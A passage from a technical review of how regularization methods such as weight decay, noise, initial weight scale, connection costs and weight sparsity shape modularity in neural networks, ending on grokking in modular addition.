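With α = 1 or 2, each squared weight is multiplied by the activity of the unit it comes from. The network can then lower the penalty by keeping a unit's activity low when its factor isn't needed. In the example of two factors that fill a square, the nonnegative code with one factor per unit had an average squared activity of 2.67, and the fully mixed code had 4.67. Both codes have outgoing weights of length 1, so multiplicative noise adds 2.67σ² to the loss of the one-factor-per-unit code and 4.67σ² to that of the mixed code, while additive noise adds 2σ² to both.

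The advantage disappears in a linear network without biases. If the inputs are independent and have equal variance, a unit's average squared activity is proportional to the sum of its squared incoming weights. In the network that copies two inputs, this sum is 1 for every unit at every angle of rotation, so again neither the mixed nor the unmixed network has an advantage. Qian and colleagues trained a linear network without biases to copy four inputs under multiplicative noise, and it formed no modules. They infer that nonlinearity and biases are probably both essential. But this control changed the units, the biases and the target functions together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

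Sparse inputs are an exception. Suppose only one input at a time is non-zero, with a value of 1. In the unmixed linear network, one hidden unit has an activity of 1 and the other has an activity of 0. After a 45-degree rotation, both have activities of size 0.71, which add up to 1.41. Poisson-like noise penalizes this sum, so it favours the unmixed network. Averaged over such inputs, the penalty for each hidden unit becomes the sum of its absolute incoming weights times the sum of its squared outgoing weights. Qian and colleagues call this mixed L1–L2 penalty L12. In a linear network with one hidden layer of 32 units, this penalty produced modules even when the inputs weren't sparse.

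In a deep network, the noise from one layer passes through all later layers, so the exact penalty becomes unwieldy. Qian and colleagues approximate it by adding up the formula above for each pair of neighbouring layers. Trained with this weighted-activity penalty and no noise, the deep network again formed four groups.

### Which penalties separated the functions

They then trained the deep network with other penalties, and with dropout:

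| Penalty or noise | Groups in the weights | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| L2 on weights | none | dense, mixed connections |
| L1 on weights | no stable result | very sparse connections |
| Mixed L1–L2 | yes | some dead units |
| Squared activity | yes | dead units |
| Squared weights times squared activity | yes | no dead units |
| Dropout of 5 per cent | yes | none reported |

A plain activity penalty acts on a unit even when the unit's outgoing weights are so small that it hardly affects the output, and this can leave the unit permanently inactive, or "dead". The weighted penalty almost vanishes when those weights are small, so the network can still use the unit later.

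The result for the L1 penalty is less certain than the result for L2, because dead units have no incoming weights to rescale, which makes the eigenvalues unstable. In the linear copying task, the smallest possible sum of absolute weights is 8, and a network can reach it with one hidden unit per input and 28 dead units. This solution is perfectly separated, but the eigenvalue gap is a poor way to detect that. Qian and colleagues describe the network they trained with an L1 penalty on this task as sparse and non-modular.

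Dropout fits the same account of noise. Switching off a unit with probability p changes its activity from h to 0, so the average squared disturbance is ph². Like the disturbance from multiplicative noise, this grows with the square of the activity. At p = 0.05, it is five times as large as the average squared disturbance from multiplicative noise at σ = 0.1. Dropout encouraged modules in this experiment, and the extra connections suggested as a possibility in the connection-cost post didn't prevent them.

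Networks of tanh or sigmoid units formed weaker groups than ReLU networks did under the same weighted-activity penalty. Qian and colleagues explain that the slope of a unit's response multiplies the penalty on its incoming weights, so the pressure to separate fades at large inputs, where tanh and sigmoid flatten out. Near zero, a tanh unit is almost linear, which brings back the tie.

The penalty also worked in tasks where the inputs weren't the factors, producing groups that matched the structure of the computation. In one version, the network had to rotate the second and third inputs by 45 degrees before applying the four functions. The first layer formed three groups, one of which handled the mixed pair, and the later layers formed four. When the rotation came after the functions, the network kept four groups until the last layer, where the mixing took place.

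### Accuracy, data and the limits of a toy task

In a small network, increasing the noise level σ separated the modules more clearly, as measured by the eigenvalue gap, but also raised the test error. The main experiments used σ = 0.1 because it roughly balanced module separation against accuracy.

The need for data is a more serious limit, because the number of examples at which modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of factors. To separate the pathways, the training data have to show that output 1 doesn't change with inputs 2, 3 and 4. That takes several examples close enough together to estimate the slope in every direction, and each new input multiplies the number of small regions to fill. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows as D·mᴰ, where D is the number of factors and m is the number of examples that one factor needs. With m = 5, four factors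 would need about 2,500 examples and eight would need about 3 million. A learner that knew the modules in advance would need only about m examples.

With enough data, networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty were more accurate than L2-trained networks when the experimenters added noise at test time, and this advantage appeared together with the modules.

Qian and colleagues also built networks with separate pathways from the start and trained them with weight decay alone. The target was a bell-shaped function of two inputs. They trained on two opposite quarters of a disc and tested on the other two. The network with separate pathways had almost the same error on both pairs. A fully connected network did much worse on the unseen quarters, and so did a network with the same narrow middle layer but no separation before it. But in a few runs out of 20, the network with separate pathways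 learned a different function that fitted the training quarters equally well.

A task with four factors is enough to refute the claim that an L2 penalty always uncovers modules, and to show that another penalty can. It is weak evidence of how often L2 fails, because the comparison doesn't include a sweep over λ. The proof of the tie doesn't establish how often L2 fails either, because it covers only linear networks. The task is also unusually clean, since every function has its own output, no sub-task helps with another, and the examples can cover the whole input space.

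Measuring individual units may also miss some structure. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies an invertible linear map to the hidden activities, then searches for separate functions. On an image model, the method couldn't find a separation for randomly shuffled labels, so it doesn't always find modules. A network can therefore fail the eigenvalue test and still keep two functions in different directions of its activity.

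### Small initial weights

Besides noise, the main source of implicit regularization is the size of the initial weights. If they are large, small adjustments are enough to fit the data, so the hidden units keep roughly the random features they started with. This is the lazy regime. If the initial weights are small, they have to grow before the hidden units can contribute, and the data determine the directions in which they grow. This is the rich, or feature-learning, regime.

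The effect is easiest to see in networks that multiply two trainable numbers for each connection. *Mind the Drift* (Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) explains that very gradual training of these networks has an L1-like preference when the initial weights are small and an L2-like preference when they are large. In Zhao's two-weight example, if one number in each pair starts at √2·α and the other at zero, training with α = 1 leads to about (0.20, 0.40), the solution with the smallest sum of squares. With α = 0.1 it leads to (0.05, 0.48), and with α = 0.01 to (0.005, 0.498), where the network relies almost entirely on the second connection.

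In a fully connected linear network, small initial weights instead make learning happen in stages. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, start from a known result for two layers. If the target has a singular value s, and z is how much of it the network has learned so far, then under suitable initial conditions z grows at the rate

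dz/dt = 2z(s − z)

Growth is slow while z is near zero, and components with larger singular values grow sooner. For a target with singular values 3 and 1, when the stronger component reaches 90 per cent of its final strength, the weaker one has reached only 3 per cent if both started at z = 0.001, but 41 per cent if both started at 0.1.

Small initial weights make a linear network learn one component at a time, but these components are the target's singular directions, which may not be the factors. For the outputs 2a + b and a + 2b, the network learns a + b first and a - b second. Small initial weights also don't assign components to individual hidden units, because every rotation of the hidden layer is still equally likely.

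### Unequal initial weights

Unequal initial weights can favour some units over others. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied when one hidden unit learns a feature while the others stay inactive. They call this specialization. Without it, several units learn redundant copies of the feature.

They describe learning as a race between pathways. Their simplest case is a linear network with two hidden units and one output. Each unit's imbalance m is its squared outgoing weight minus the sum of its squared incoming weights. If the feature has strength s, the unit's learning speed depends on √(4s² + m²). With s = 1, this quantity is 2 for a balanced unit and 2.83 for one with an imbalance of 2. If the faster unit learns the feature before the slower one starts, no error remains for the slower one to correct, and the network specializes.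 In their calculations, the solution changes sharply from shared to specialized as the gap between the faster unit's imbalance and the slower unit's grows.

In this model, training leaves the imbalance unchanged only if there is no weight decay. Under very gradual training with an L2 penalty, the imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the training time. Weight decay therefore removes the head start unless the race ends first. The L2 penalty is the same whether one unit carries a feature for an output or two identical units each carry half of it, so weight decay doesn't favor either arrangement.

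Jarvis and colleagues also trained nonlinear students with two hidden units on a teacher with one. With both ReLU and sigmoid-like units, specialization depended most on how unequal the two initial outgoing weights were, though the overall size of the weights also mattered. Earlier work had concluded that sigmoid-like networks specialize and ReLU networks don't, but Jarvis and colleagues reversed both results by choosing suitable initial weights.

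They then tested the idea on the Shapes3D images with a variational autoencoder. In the encoder (the half that compresses the image), they multiplied the usual initial weights by g in the first block and by 1/g in the last layer. Smaller values of g gave better disentanglement scores with about the same reconstruction error. They describe the experiment as preliminary, and it covers one type of network on one dataset.

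Specialization matters when a network learns a second task. In a specialized student, elastic weight consolidation, which protects the weights most important to the first task, could protect the unit in use and let the unused one learn. In a student with redundant units, all the weights looked equally important, so the method either blocked new learning or allowed forgetting. But specialization here means that one unit, rather than two, represents the teacher's single feature, so the experiment couldn't test whether different features end up in different units.

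### Small weights and decay in transformers

Experiments on transformers test whether a network reuses parts of a computation. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a GPT-2-style model on four operations: add 5, add 1, subtract 2 and subtract 8. Each example contains a number followed by two operations and some irrelevant numbers, so 23 with "add 5, add 1" should give 29. Training covers 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of operations, leaving out "subtract 2, subtract 8" and the reverse. No pair in the training data has a total effect of −10, so a network can't solve the missing pairs by copying the answer to another pair.

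Zhang and colleagues held weight decay at 0.01 and varied the size of the initial weights. With large initial weights, the model memorized its examples and did badly even on new examples of familiar pairs. With medium weights, it handled familiar pairs but not the missing pairs. With small weights, it handled both. In a smaller model used for closer study, the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1/nᵞ for a layer with n inputs, and setting γ to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 produced the three outcomes. For n = 400, the standard deviations are about 0.3, 0.05 and 0.008. Stronger weight decay moved the model in the same direction as smaller initial weights.

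When Zhang and colleagues blocked the information about the second operation, the models that solved the missing pairs produced similar outputs for inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 23 with "add 5" and 27 with "add 1". The models that failed on those pairs showed little such similarity. This suggests that the successful models computed one operation at a time. Their weight matrices also had a lower stable rank, and the incoming weights of many of their units lined up along a few directions.

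This is good evidence of reusable steps, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether each operation had its own units. A few shared directions can serve all the operations, as in the experiments on weight decay and rank.

They found similar benefits on other tasks. An image generator trained on four combinations of size, colour and shape drew a triangle when prompted for a small red circle, a combination not in its training data. With smaller initial weights, it drew the circle. On COGS, a test of sentence interpretation, models trained with two different settings both scored above 99 per cent on familiar patterns, but the one with small initial weights and strong weight decay did better on new patterns. Because the initial weights and the weight decay both differed, the comparison can't show how much weight decay contributed.

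The effects of initial scale and weight decay partly overlap. *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs* (2025) trained language models with 180 million weights from several initial scales. With a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0 or 0.1, the final size of the weights still depended on the initial scale, while with λ = 1 all the models reached similarly small weights.

Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, retested the idea on a related task and found that stronger weight decay isn't always better. A small transformer had to apply two of eight random rearrangements of 16 symbols, and its training left out about 30 per cent of the pairs. Without weight decay, accuracy on the omitted pairs was about 15 per cent at every initial scale, which Ali treats as chance. Accuracy reached 90 per cent with weight decay at λ = 0.001, but at 0.003 or more it fell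 back to chance except at the smaller initial scales.

Moderate initial weights also worked better than the smallest ones. With a moderate scale, all 12 runs scored at least 84 per cent, but with less than half that scale, only eight runs scored above 50 per cent. According to Ali, memorized answers grow at the same speed whatever the initial scale, but the shared rule grows more slowly from smaller weights and may not develop before training ends.

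The timing of weight decay also mattered. In runs of 20,000 steps, decay during only the first 5,000 steps gave 15 per cent, while the same decay during only the next 5,000 gave 93 per cent, about as good as decay throughout. In Ali's account, decay helps after the network has memorized its examples because shrinking the memorized answers brings back error, which the network can then remove by learning the shared rule.

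This account doesn't easily explain why moving the first window 400 steps later, to run from step 400 to step 5,400, raised accuracy from 15 to 93 per cent. The two windows overlap almost completely, and according to Ali's theory, decay in the earliest steps has no effect. The move added decay from step 5,000 to step 5,400, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy rose because of that or because decay was removed from the first 400 steps. The amount of decay is also puzzling, because with the update rule and learning rate that Ali gives, λ = 0.001 would shrink an unused weight by only 6 per cent over the whole run.

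Ali's two-layer transformers also failed on SCAN, a test of following simple commands, under every decay schedule. Zhang and colleagues had reported gains on SCAN with GPT-2-style models, so the benefit may depend on the architecture.

### Gradient noise and large learning rates

Small batches add another kind of noise, because the gradient of a batch differs from the average gradient. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, approximate the effect by adding a penalty to the loss:

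(η/4) × the average squared length of the batch gradient

A larger learning rate η strengthens the penalty, and so does a smaller batch, because its gradient is noisier.

One experiment tested the formula on a two-layer linear network that must copy 16 inputs while the targets contain random errors. If the errors are equally strong in every output, the penalty on networks that copy perfectly is proportional to the sum of squared weights in the two layers, so gradient noise acts like an L2 penalty. With the paper's learning rate of 0.02 and batch size of 64, the strength of this penalty corresponds to λ = 0.01.

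It also leaves the same tie, because the penalty is smallest whenever the first layer is a rotation or reflection and the second layer undoes it. The trained networks came close to such solutions. When the errors were stronger in some outputs than in others, the first layer stretched its inputs unequally, but the noise still didn't determine how the hidden units were rotated. In any fully connected linear network, the tie under plain gradient descent also holds with small batches.

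Adding weight decay did favour the unmixed solution in this experiment, but only because of the network's design. Each layer had a residual connection, which adds the layer's input to the output of its trainable weights, so copying the input needs no trainable weights. For two inputs, rotating by an angle θ and back requires trainable weights whose squares add up to 8(1 − cos θ), which is 0 for the unmixed network and 2.34 at 45 degrees. However, the residual connections determine what counts as unmixed, and they preserve the inputs as given, whether or not those inputs are the factors.

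Gradient noise can have more effects in nonlinear networks. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) conjectures that noise at large learning rates favours hidden units that respond to few training examples. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) argues that the noise draws networks towards simpler sub-networks. For example, when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, their gradient is zero on every batch, so gradient noise can't move them away from zero. Noise of constant strength would not have this effect because it would keep moving the weights.

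Simpler networks aren't necessarily modular, and the evidence that gradient noise simplifies networks is mixed. Corlouer and colleagues found that gradient noise slowed learning in deep linear networks but didn't change the order in which they learned components. They also cite experiments on image models and transformers in which switching from high to low noise during training led to the same solution as using low noise throughout. Those experiments used new data at every step, so their results may not apply to networks that see the same examples many times.

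Large learning rates have effects separate from batch noise. Sanyal and colleagues analysed them in the networks that multiply two numbers for each connection. Finite steps lower the effective starting size of the weights, often most for the connections that a sparse solution needs. This penalizes those connections relatively more and favours solutions with more connections. When successive gradients point the same way, the steps also add a directional push, which can strengthen or outweigh the reduction in effective starting size. Once training begins to oscillate, the pushes mostly cancel, but the reduction keeps accumulating. In one of their examples, a learning rate of 0.3 gave a sparser solution than 0.4, while in other cases a large learning rate helped to recover the sparse solution.

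## Experiments with penalties designed to separate modules

An L2 penalty often favors neither mixed nor unmixed networks, whatever the value of λ. The weight-times-activity penalty can favor one over the other, and so can penalties that depend only on the connections. These penalize the number of connections, the sum of their absolute weights, their length, or specifically the connections between chosen groups.

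### Connection costs in evolved networks

In the network that copies two inputs, the unmixed solution has four connections, while a rotation by anything other than a multiple of 90 degrees needs all eight. If every connection adds the same penalty regardless of its weight, the total penalty is therefore twice as high for a mixed network. Gradient descent can't use such a penalty directly, because a small change in a weight doesn't change the number of connections. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2012) used simulated evolution instead.

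In their main task, a network receives a pattern on a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns in each half count as objects, and the network must decide whether both halves contain one. The task divides naturally among a detector for each half and a unit that combines their outputs. Each run starts with 1,000 random networks. Mutations add or remove connections and change weights, and better networks leave more copies.

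In 50 runs, selection depended only on accuracy over all 256 patterns. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost, although the cost counted only a quarter of the time. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all connections, with each hidden unit placed where it made the sum smallest. After 25,000 generations, the best networks differed sharply:

| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and connection cost |
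|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with units that solve each half perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |

The higher Q partly reflected the structure of the task, since many of the groups matched its two halves. This match also helped networks adapt to a new task. Clune and colleagues took networks with perfect accuracy and changed the question to whether either half contained an object. Networks that had evolved with a penalty on connections adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

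A search for accurate networks at every combination of cost and Q helped to explain the result. It found perfect networks at almost every combination, so selection for accuracy alone did not favor modular networks. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, however, Q rose as cost fell.

Several controls support this explanation. Replacing the connection cost with a random number didn't produce the effect, so the effect doesn't come just from selecting for two things at once. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modules. The results were similar when the cost was based on the number of connections instead of their length, when the positions of the inputs were shuffled, and when the cost was always applied during selection.

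But Q also rose on a task without natural parts, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on. The increase was smaller than on the original task, but it shows that a connection cost can create groups that match nothing in the problem. On tasks made of separate logic problems, by contrast, networks with a connection cost formed the right modules in nearly every run. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that connection costs also led networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy when the task was hierarchical.

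These networks had at most 16 hidden units, and each weight could take only four whole-number values. Larger networks need a penalty that works with gradient descent.

### An L1 penalty on the weights of many tasks

The usual substitute for counting connections is an L1 penalty. When it covers all the weights of the copying network, it lines up the hidden units with the inputs and outputs, even if those are mixtures of the factors. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, avoid this problem by penalizing only the last layer of a network that learns many tasks. An encoder turns each input into a set of features, which all the tasks share. Each task then has its own linear predictor, with the penalty

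λ Σⱼ |weights from feature j to the task's outputs|

where the bars denote length. For a task with a single output, this is an ordinary L1 penalty. Batch or layer normalization fixes the scale of the features, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by enlarging the features and reducing the weights.

Suppose one task is to report factor a and another to report factor b. If the encoder stores a and b separately, each task needs one weight of 1. If it stores 0.71(a − b) and 0.71(a + b), each task needs two weights of size 0.71, which raises the sum of absolute weights from 1 to 1.41 per task. The sum of squares is 1 in both cases, so an L2 penalty favors neither encoding.

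Other tasks can favour the mixed features. Predicting a + b takes two weights of 1 if the features are separate, but only one weight of 1.41 if they are mixed. The features the L1 penalty recovers therefore depend on the tasks.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, sparse predictors recover the true factors up to their order and scale. The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks and replaces the L1 penalty with a strict limit, so that each predictor may use no more features than the number of factors its task depends on. The main condition is that, for every factor, the tasks that don't use it must between them use all the others. With two factors, a and b, some tasks must use only a and others only b. If every task used both, mixed features would satisfy the limit just as well. Tasks that use several factors must also not keep repeating a fixed combination of them,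 such as a + b.

The factors needn't be independent here. The variety of the tasks determines whether the best code separates them, whereas in the results of Whittington and Dorrell's groups, the distribution of the factors does.

Lachapelle and colleagues tested the method on the Shapes3D images. Each task was to predict a weighted sum of a few of the factors, and they measured how strongly each learned feature correlated with its matching factor. In every setting, the L1 penalty gave high scores at some values of λ, equal to or better than those of the alternatives. One alternative used an L2 penalty and then applied independent component analysis, a standard method for unmixing independent signals. Strong correlations between the factors badly hurt this alternative but not the L1 penalty.

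Raising λ helped only up to a point. At very large values, the features were no longer a linear mixture of the true factors, so no linear map could have recovered them. The best λ is also hard to choose without knowing the factors, because mixed and separate features can have equally low test error.

Another test of the method used photographs from miniImageNet, where the network had to learn new categories from a few examples. Moderate sparsity barely changed accuracy, while stronger sparsity lowered it. The predictors for different tasks shared some features, but the photographs have no known factors to check those features against.

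### Charging more for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced a gradient-based penalty on connection length, which they call brain-inspired modular training. They give every unit a position in space and add the penalty

λ Σ dᵢⱼ|wᵢⱼ|

to the loss, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between units i and j. If all the distances are equal, this is an L1 penalty. The inspiration is that long connections in the brain take up more space and energy.

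Suppose the copying network's units stand 1 apart within each layer, and the layers are 0.1 apart. Taking the sideways and vertical distances together, a straight connection has length 0.1 and a diagonal one has length 1.1. With λ = 1, the penalties are:

| Copying network | L1 penalty | Distance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unmixed | 4 | 0.4 |
| Fully mixed | 5.66 | 3.39 |
| Unmixed, hidden units in the wrong order | 4 | 4.4 |

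The distance-weighted penalty is more than eight times as high for the fully mixed network as for the unmixed one, so it favors the unmixed network much more strongly than the L1 penalty does. But it is even higher for an unmixed network whose hidden units are in the wrong order, although that network has the same groups and the same Q of 0.5 as the correctly ordered one. Gradient descent can get stuck in such arrangements. Liu and colleagues therefore pause training every 200 steps and swap units within a layer if that shortens the connections. Each unit keeps its connections when it is swapped, so the network's outputs stay the same.

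In one experiment, a network had to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. An L1 penalty alone made it sparse but not modular. When distances and swapping were added, the network formed two parallel modules, and its test error was lower than with the L1 penalty alone, though slightly higher than with no penalty. Liu and colleagues judged modularity mainly by looking at diagrams of the connections and didn't compute a score such as Q.

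Other tasks gave clearer evidence that the network recovered the structure of the task. When one output depended only on x₂ and x₄ and the other only on x₁ and x₃, the network split into two modules, each using only the inputs its output depended on. When the three outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², one layer kept just three active units, one for each square, so the network computed the shared squares once and reused them.

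Performance worsened by different amounts across tasks. Test loss rose from 0.0058 to 0.0074 on the task with separate inputs and from 0.000011 to 0.000085 on the task with shared squares. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. The digit network became sparser and more modular as λ rose in stages from 0.001 to 0.3, but each stage also added 10,000 training steps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of λ.

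When trained on addition modulo 59, the network formed three modules that don't correspond to obvious sub-tasks. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. The modules therefore seem to supply partial evidence that the network adds up. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters in a majority vote, but if each module could find the answer alone, the other two should still be right after one is removed. Changing the initial weights by about one part in a million changed many of the later connections, which suggests that the details of the wiring depend on the course of training as well as the task.

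Recurrent networks trained with a penalty on long connections also develop modular wiring, with functionally similar units close together. But many of their units respond to mixtures of task variables, so the representation is not disentangled even though the wiring is modular.

The wiring can also follow the geometry more than the task. In *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, recurrent networks with a brain-like layout first developed a structure that followed the geometry, then lost part of it as they learned the task. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies distance-weighted penalties to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, and adds methods for checking what the resulting modules do.

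### Penalizing links between chosen clusters

Experimenters can also assign units to clusters before training and penalize the connections between clusters. Earlier, in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues trained networks directly to group their connections and found that the groups became clearer with little loss of accuracy.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a simple score:

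C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training minimizes the usual classification loss minus λC. If each cluster of the copying network contains one input, one hidden unit and one output, C is 1 for the unmixed network and 0.5 for the fully mixed one. Shrinking every weight by the same factor doesn't change C, so the network can raise C only by moving weight into the clusters.

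Golechha and colleagues divided the units into equal blocks in their existing order. They report results for λ = 40 and found similar results at other values. The results may be similar partly because 40 is already very large. With four clusters, raising C in one layer from its chance level of 0.25 to 1 lowers the total loss by 30, while random guessing among ten classes gives a classification loss of only 2.3. Once C is close to 1, increasing λ has little further effect.

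A score of 1 means that the clusters are wired separately, but they may not have different functions. Two identical columns of units would score 1, and so would clusters that each handle an arbitrary mixture of sub-tasks. If the penalty covers only some layers, the other layers can also mix the factors before the clusters receive them. For example, Golechha and colleagues penalized connections only in GPT-2's feed-forward layers, so the attention layers could still mix information.

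The 2025 paper tested what the clusters do by switching them on and off in a network that classified small photographs into ten classes. One cluster could recognize deer almost by itself, and the network failed to recognize deer without it. In a GPT-2 model with four clusters, one or two clusters were enough to predict most examples correctly, whereas an ordinarily trained model needed three or four for a large share of examples. The paper concluded that the clusters specialize.

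In a revised abstract, Golechha and colleagues reverse that conclusion, reporting that clustered models show no more task specialization than others, although they form smaller circuits. A circuit here is the part of the network that remains after removing connections a task doesn't need. The penalty may partly explain the smaller circuits, because a layer with four separate clusters has lost three quarters of its possible connections. On this evidence, the cluster loss separates connections into clusters but doesn't make those clusters match parts of the task.

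### Language models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested sparse connectivity in language models without choosing any clusters in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each AdamW step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights kept during the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

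This procedure removes even the unneeded connections that noisy gradients would keep nonzero under AdamW's weight decay alone. Training also used that weight decay, with λ = 0.1. A weight set to zero still receives gradient updates, and it stays nonzero if an update makes it large enough to rank among the weights the procedure keeps.

A limit on the number of weights can break the tie between rotated versions of the copying network. If each of its two matrices may keep only two of its four weights, a network rotated by 30 degrees keeps the weights of 0.87 and loses those of 0.5. This leaves each hidden unit connected to one input and one output, as an L1 penalty does, and further training restores the remaining weights to 1.

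Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they fixed as many units as possible at their average activity to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so its units were necessary as well as sufficient.

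Part of the sixteenfold difference may come from how it was measured. The search removes whole units, then counts the connections between those that remain. In a dense model, nearly all of these connections have non-zero weights, so two groups of ten units in neighbouring layers add about 100 connections to the count, even if only a few matter.

The circuits' contents are stronger evidence of useful parts. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit has nine connections, and its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

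Another circuit detects nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would therefore dilute the signal and cause errors, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same errors, so the method was not peculiar to the sparse model.

These circuits match recognizable steps of the task, but the researchers picked them for closer study because they looked simple. The bracket circuit's components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and for more complex tasks, many units still carried parts of several concepts. The researchers also examined one task at a time. Two tasks can each have a small circuit and still share units, so small circuits don't show that the model as a whole divides into modules.

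### What greater sparsity costs

When Gao and colleagues made a model of fixed size sparser, its circuits became smaller but its predictions got worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights produced smaller circuits and better predictions, because the network had more freedom in where to place its connections. More training data lowered the prediction loss but generally made the circuits larger.

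Other measures of interpretability didn't always improve with sparsity. When Gao and colleagues restricted each unit in a circuit to two values, on or off, the circuits tended to work better in models with more non-zero weights. The models also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point, which helped make the circuits interpretable, but restricting activations much further made the trade-off worse.

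They also tried a smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights instead of a fixed limit. At high strengths, the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning. They had to set a minimum value for the penalty to prevent this, and the results were still slightly worse than with the fixed limit. So here too, strengthening a penalty that favours separation can shut down the network before it finds better parts.

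The biggest drawback of the sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because current chips multiply dense matrices far more efficiently. Gao and colleagues conclude that such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists the computation required as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

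Later work supports the claim that the remaining connections are easier to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually in OpenAI's coding model and in a sparse model trained on simple stories, but not in dense models. Having an explanation for each weight makes a circuit easier to trace, but it doesn't show that the weights form groups.

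Gao and colleagues also explored whether a sparse model could help explain an existing dense one. They kept the dense model fixed and trained a sparse model together with "bridges", simple maps that translate the activity of each layer from one model to the other. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. At least in these two cases, the dense model seems to contain a similar signal, but spread over many units.

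## Arithmetic tasks: weight decay and the switch from memorizing to a structured solution

Small arithmetic tasks provide the best-known evidence that weight decay can change the kind of solution a network finds. The usual task is addition modulo a prime p, in which the network receives two whole numbers below p and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. There are only p² possible pairs, so experimenters can train on some and test on all the others.

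Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network on 20 per cent of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. After 1,000 steps it answered every training question correctly but still failed on most of the others. Its accuracy on the rest later rose abruptly, passing 99 per cent at step 33,000. This delayed switch from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking, and Power and colleagues first described it in 2022.

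### Addition as rotation

Networks that have generalized on this task often compute addition as rotation. Each number a corresponds to the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then adds their angles, and a full turn has no effect, just as subtracting p doesn't change the remainder. With p = 23 and k = 1, each number is about 15.65 degrees further round the circle than the last. The angles of 20 and 8 are about 313 and 125 degrees. They add up to one full turn and 78 degrees, which is the angle of 5, the correct remainder.

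He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, show how a network with one hidden layer can learn a structured solution to modular addition. They trained a network with 512 ReLU hidden units on all the sums modulo 23, with a separate input and output for each number. In every hidden unit, the incoming weight from number j came close to α cos(ωj + φ), and the outgoing weight to answer j came close to β cos(ωj + 2φ), where ω = 2πk/23. Each unit had a single frequency k, and its outgoing phase was twice its incoming phase. The solution is structured in the sense that four numbers (k, φ, α and β) approximately describe each unit's 46 weights.

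The theory is simplest if the units square their input instead of applying the ReLU. For the numbers x and y, a unit then computes [cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ)]², which contains a useful signal and several unwanted terms. He and colleagues found that the phases of the units with a given frequency spread evenly round the circle. The unwanted terms then cancel when the outputs add up the units' contributions, and the average contribution to answer z is

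cos²(ω(x − y)/2) · cos(ω(x + y − z))

The second factor is largest when z is the correct remainder. The first is the same for every answer, so it affects only the size of the scores. With a single frequency, the correct answer's nearest neighbours on the circle score almost as much as it does (cos 15.65°, or 0.96 times as much). Other frequencies put different answers next to each other, so the wrong answers' scores mostly cancel when the frequencies are added. If x and y differ, adding all 11 distinct frequencies for p = 23 gives the correct answer a score of 5.25. The remainders of 2x and 2y score 2.38 each, and every other answer scores −0.5.

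### The older account: a cheaper circuit wins

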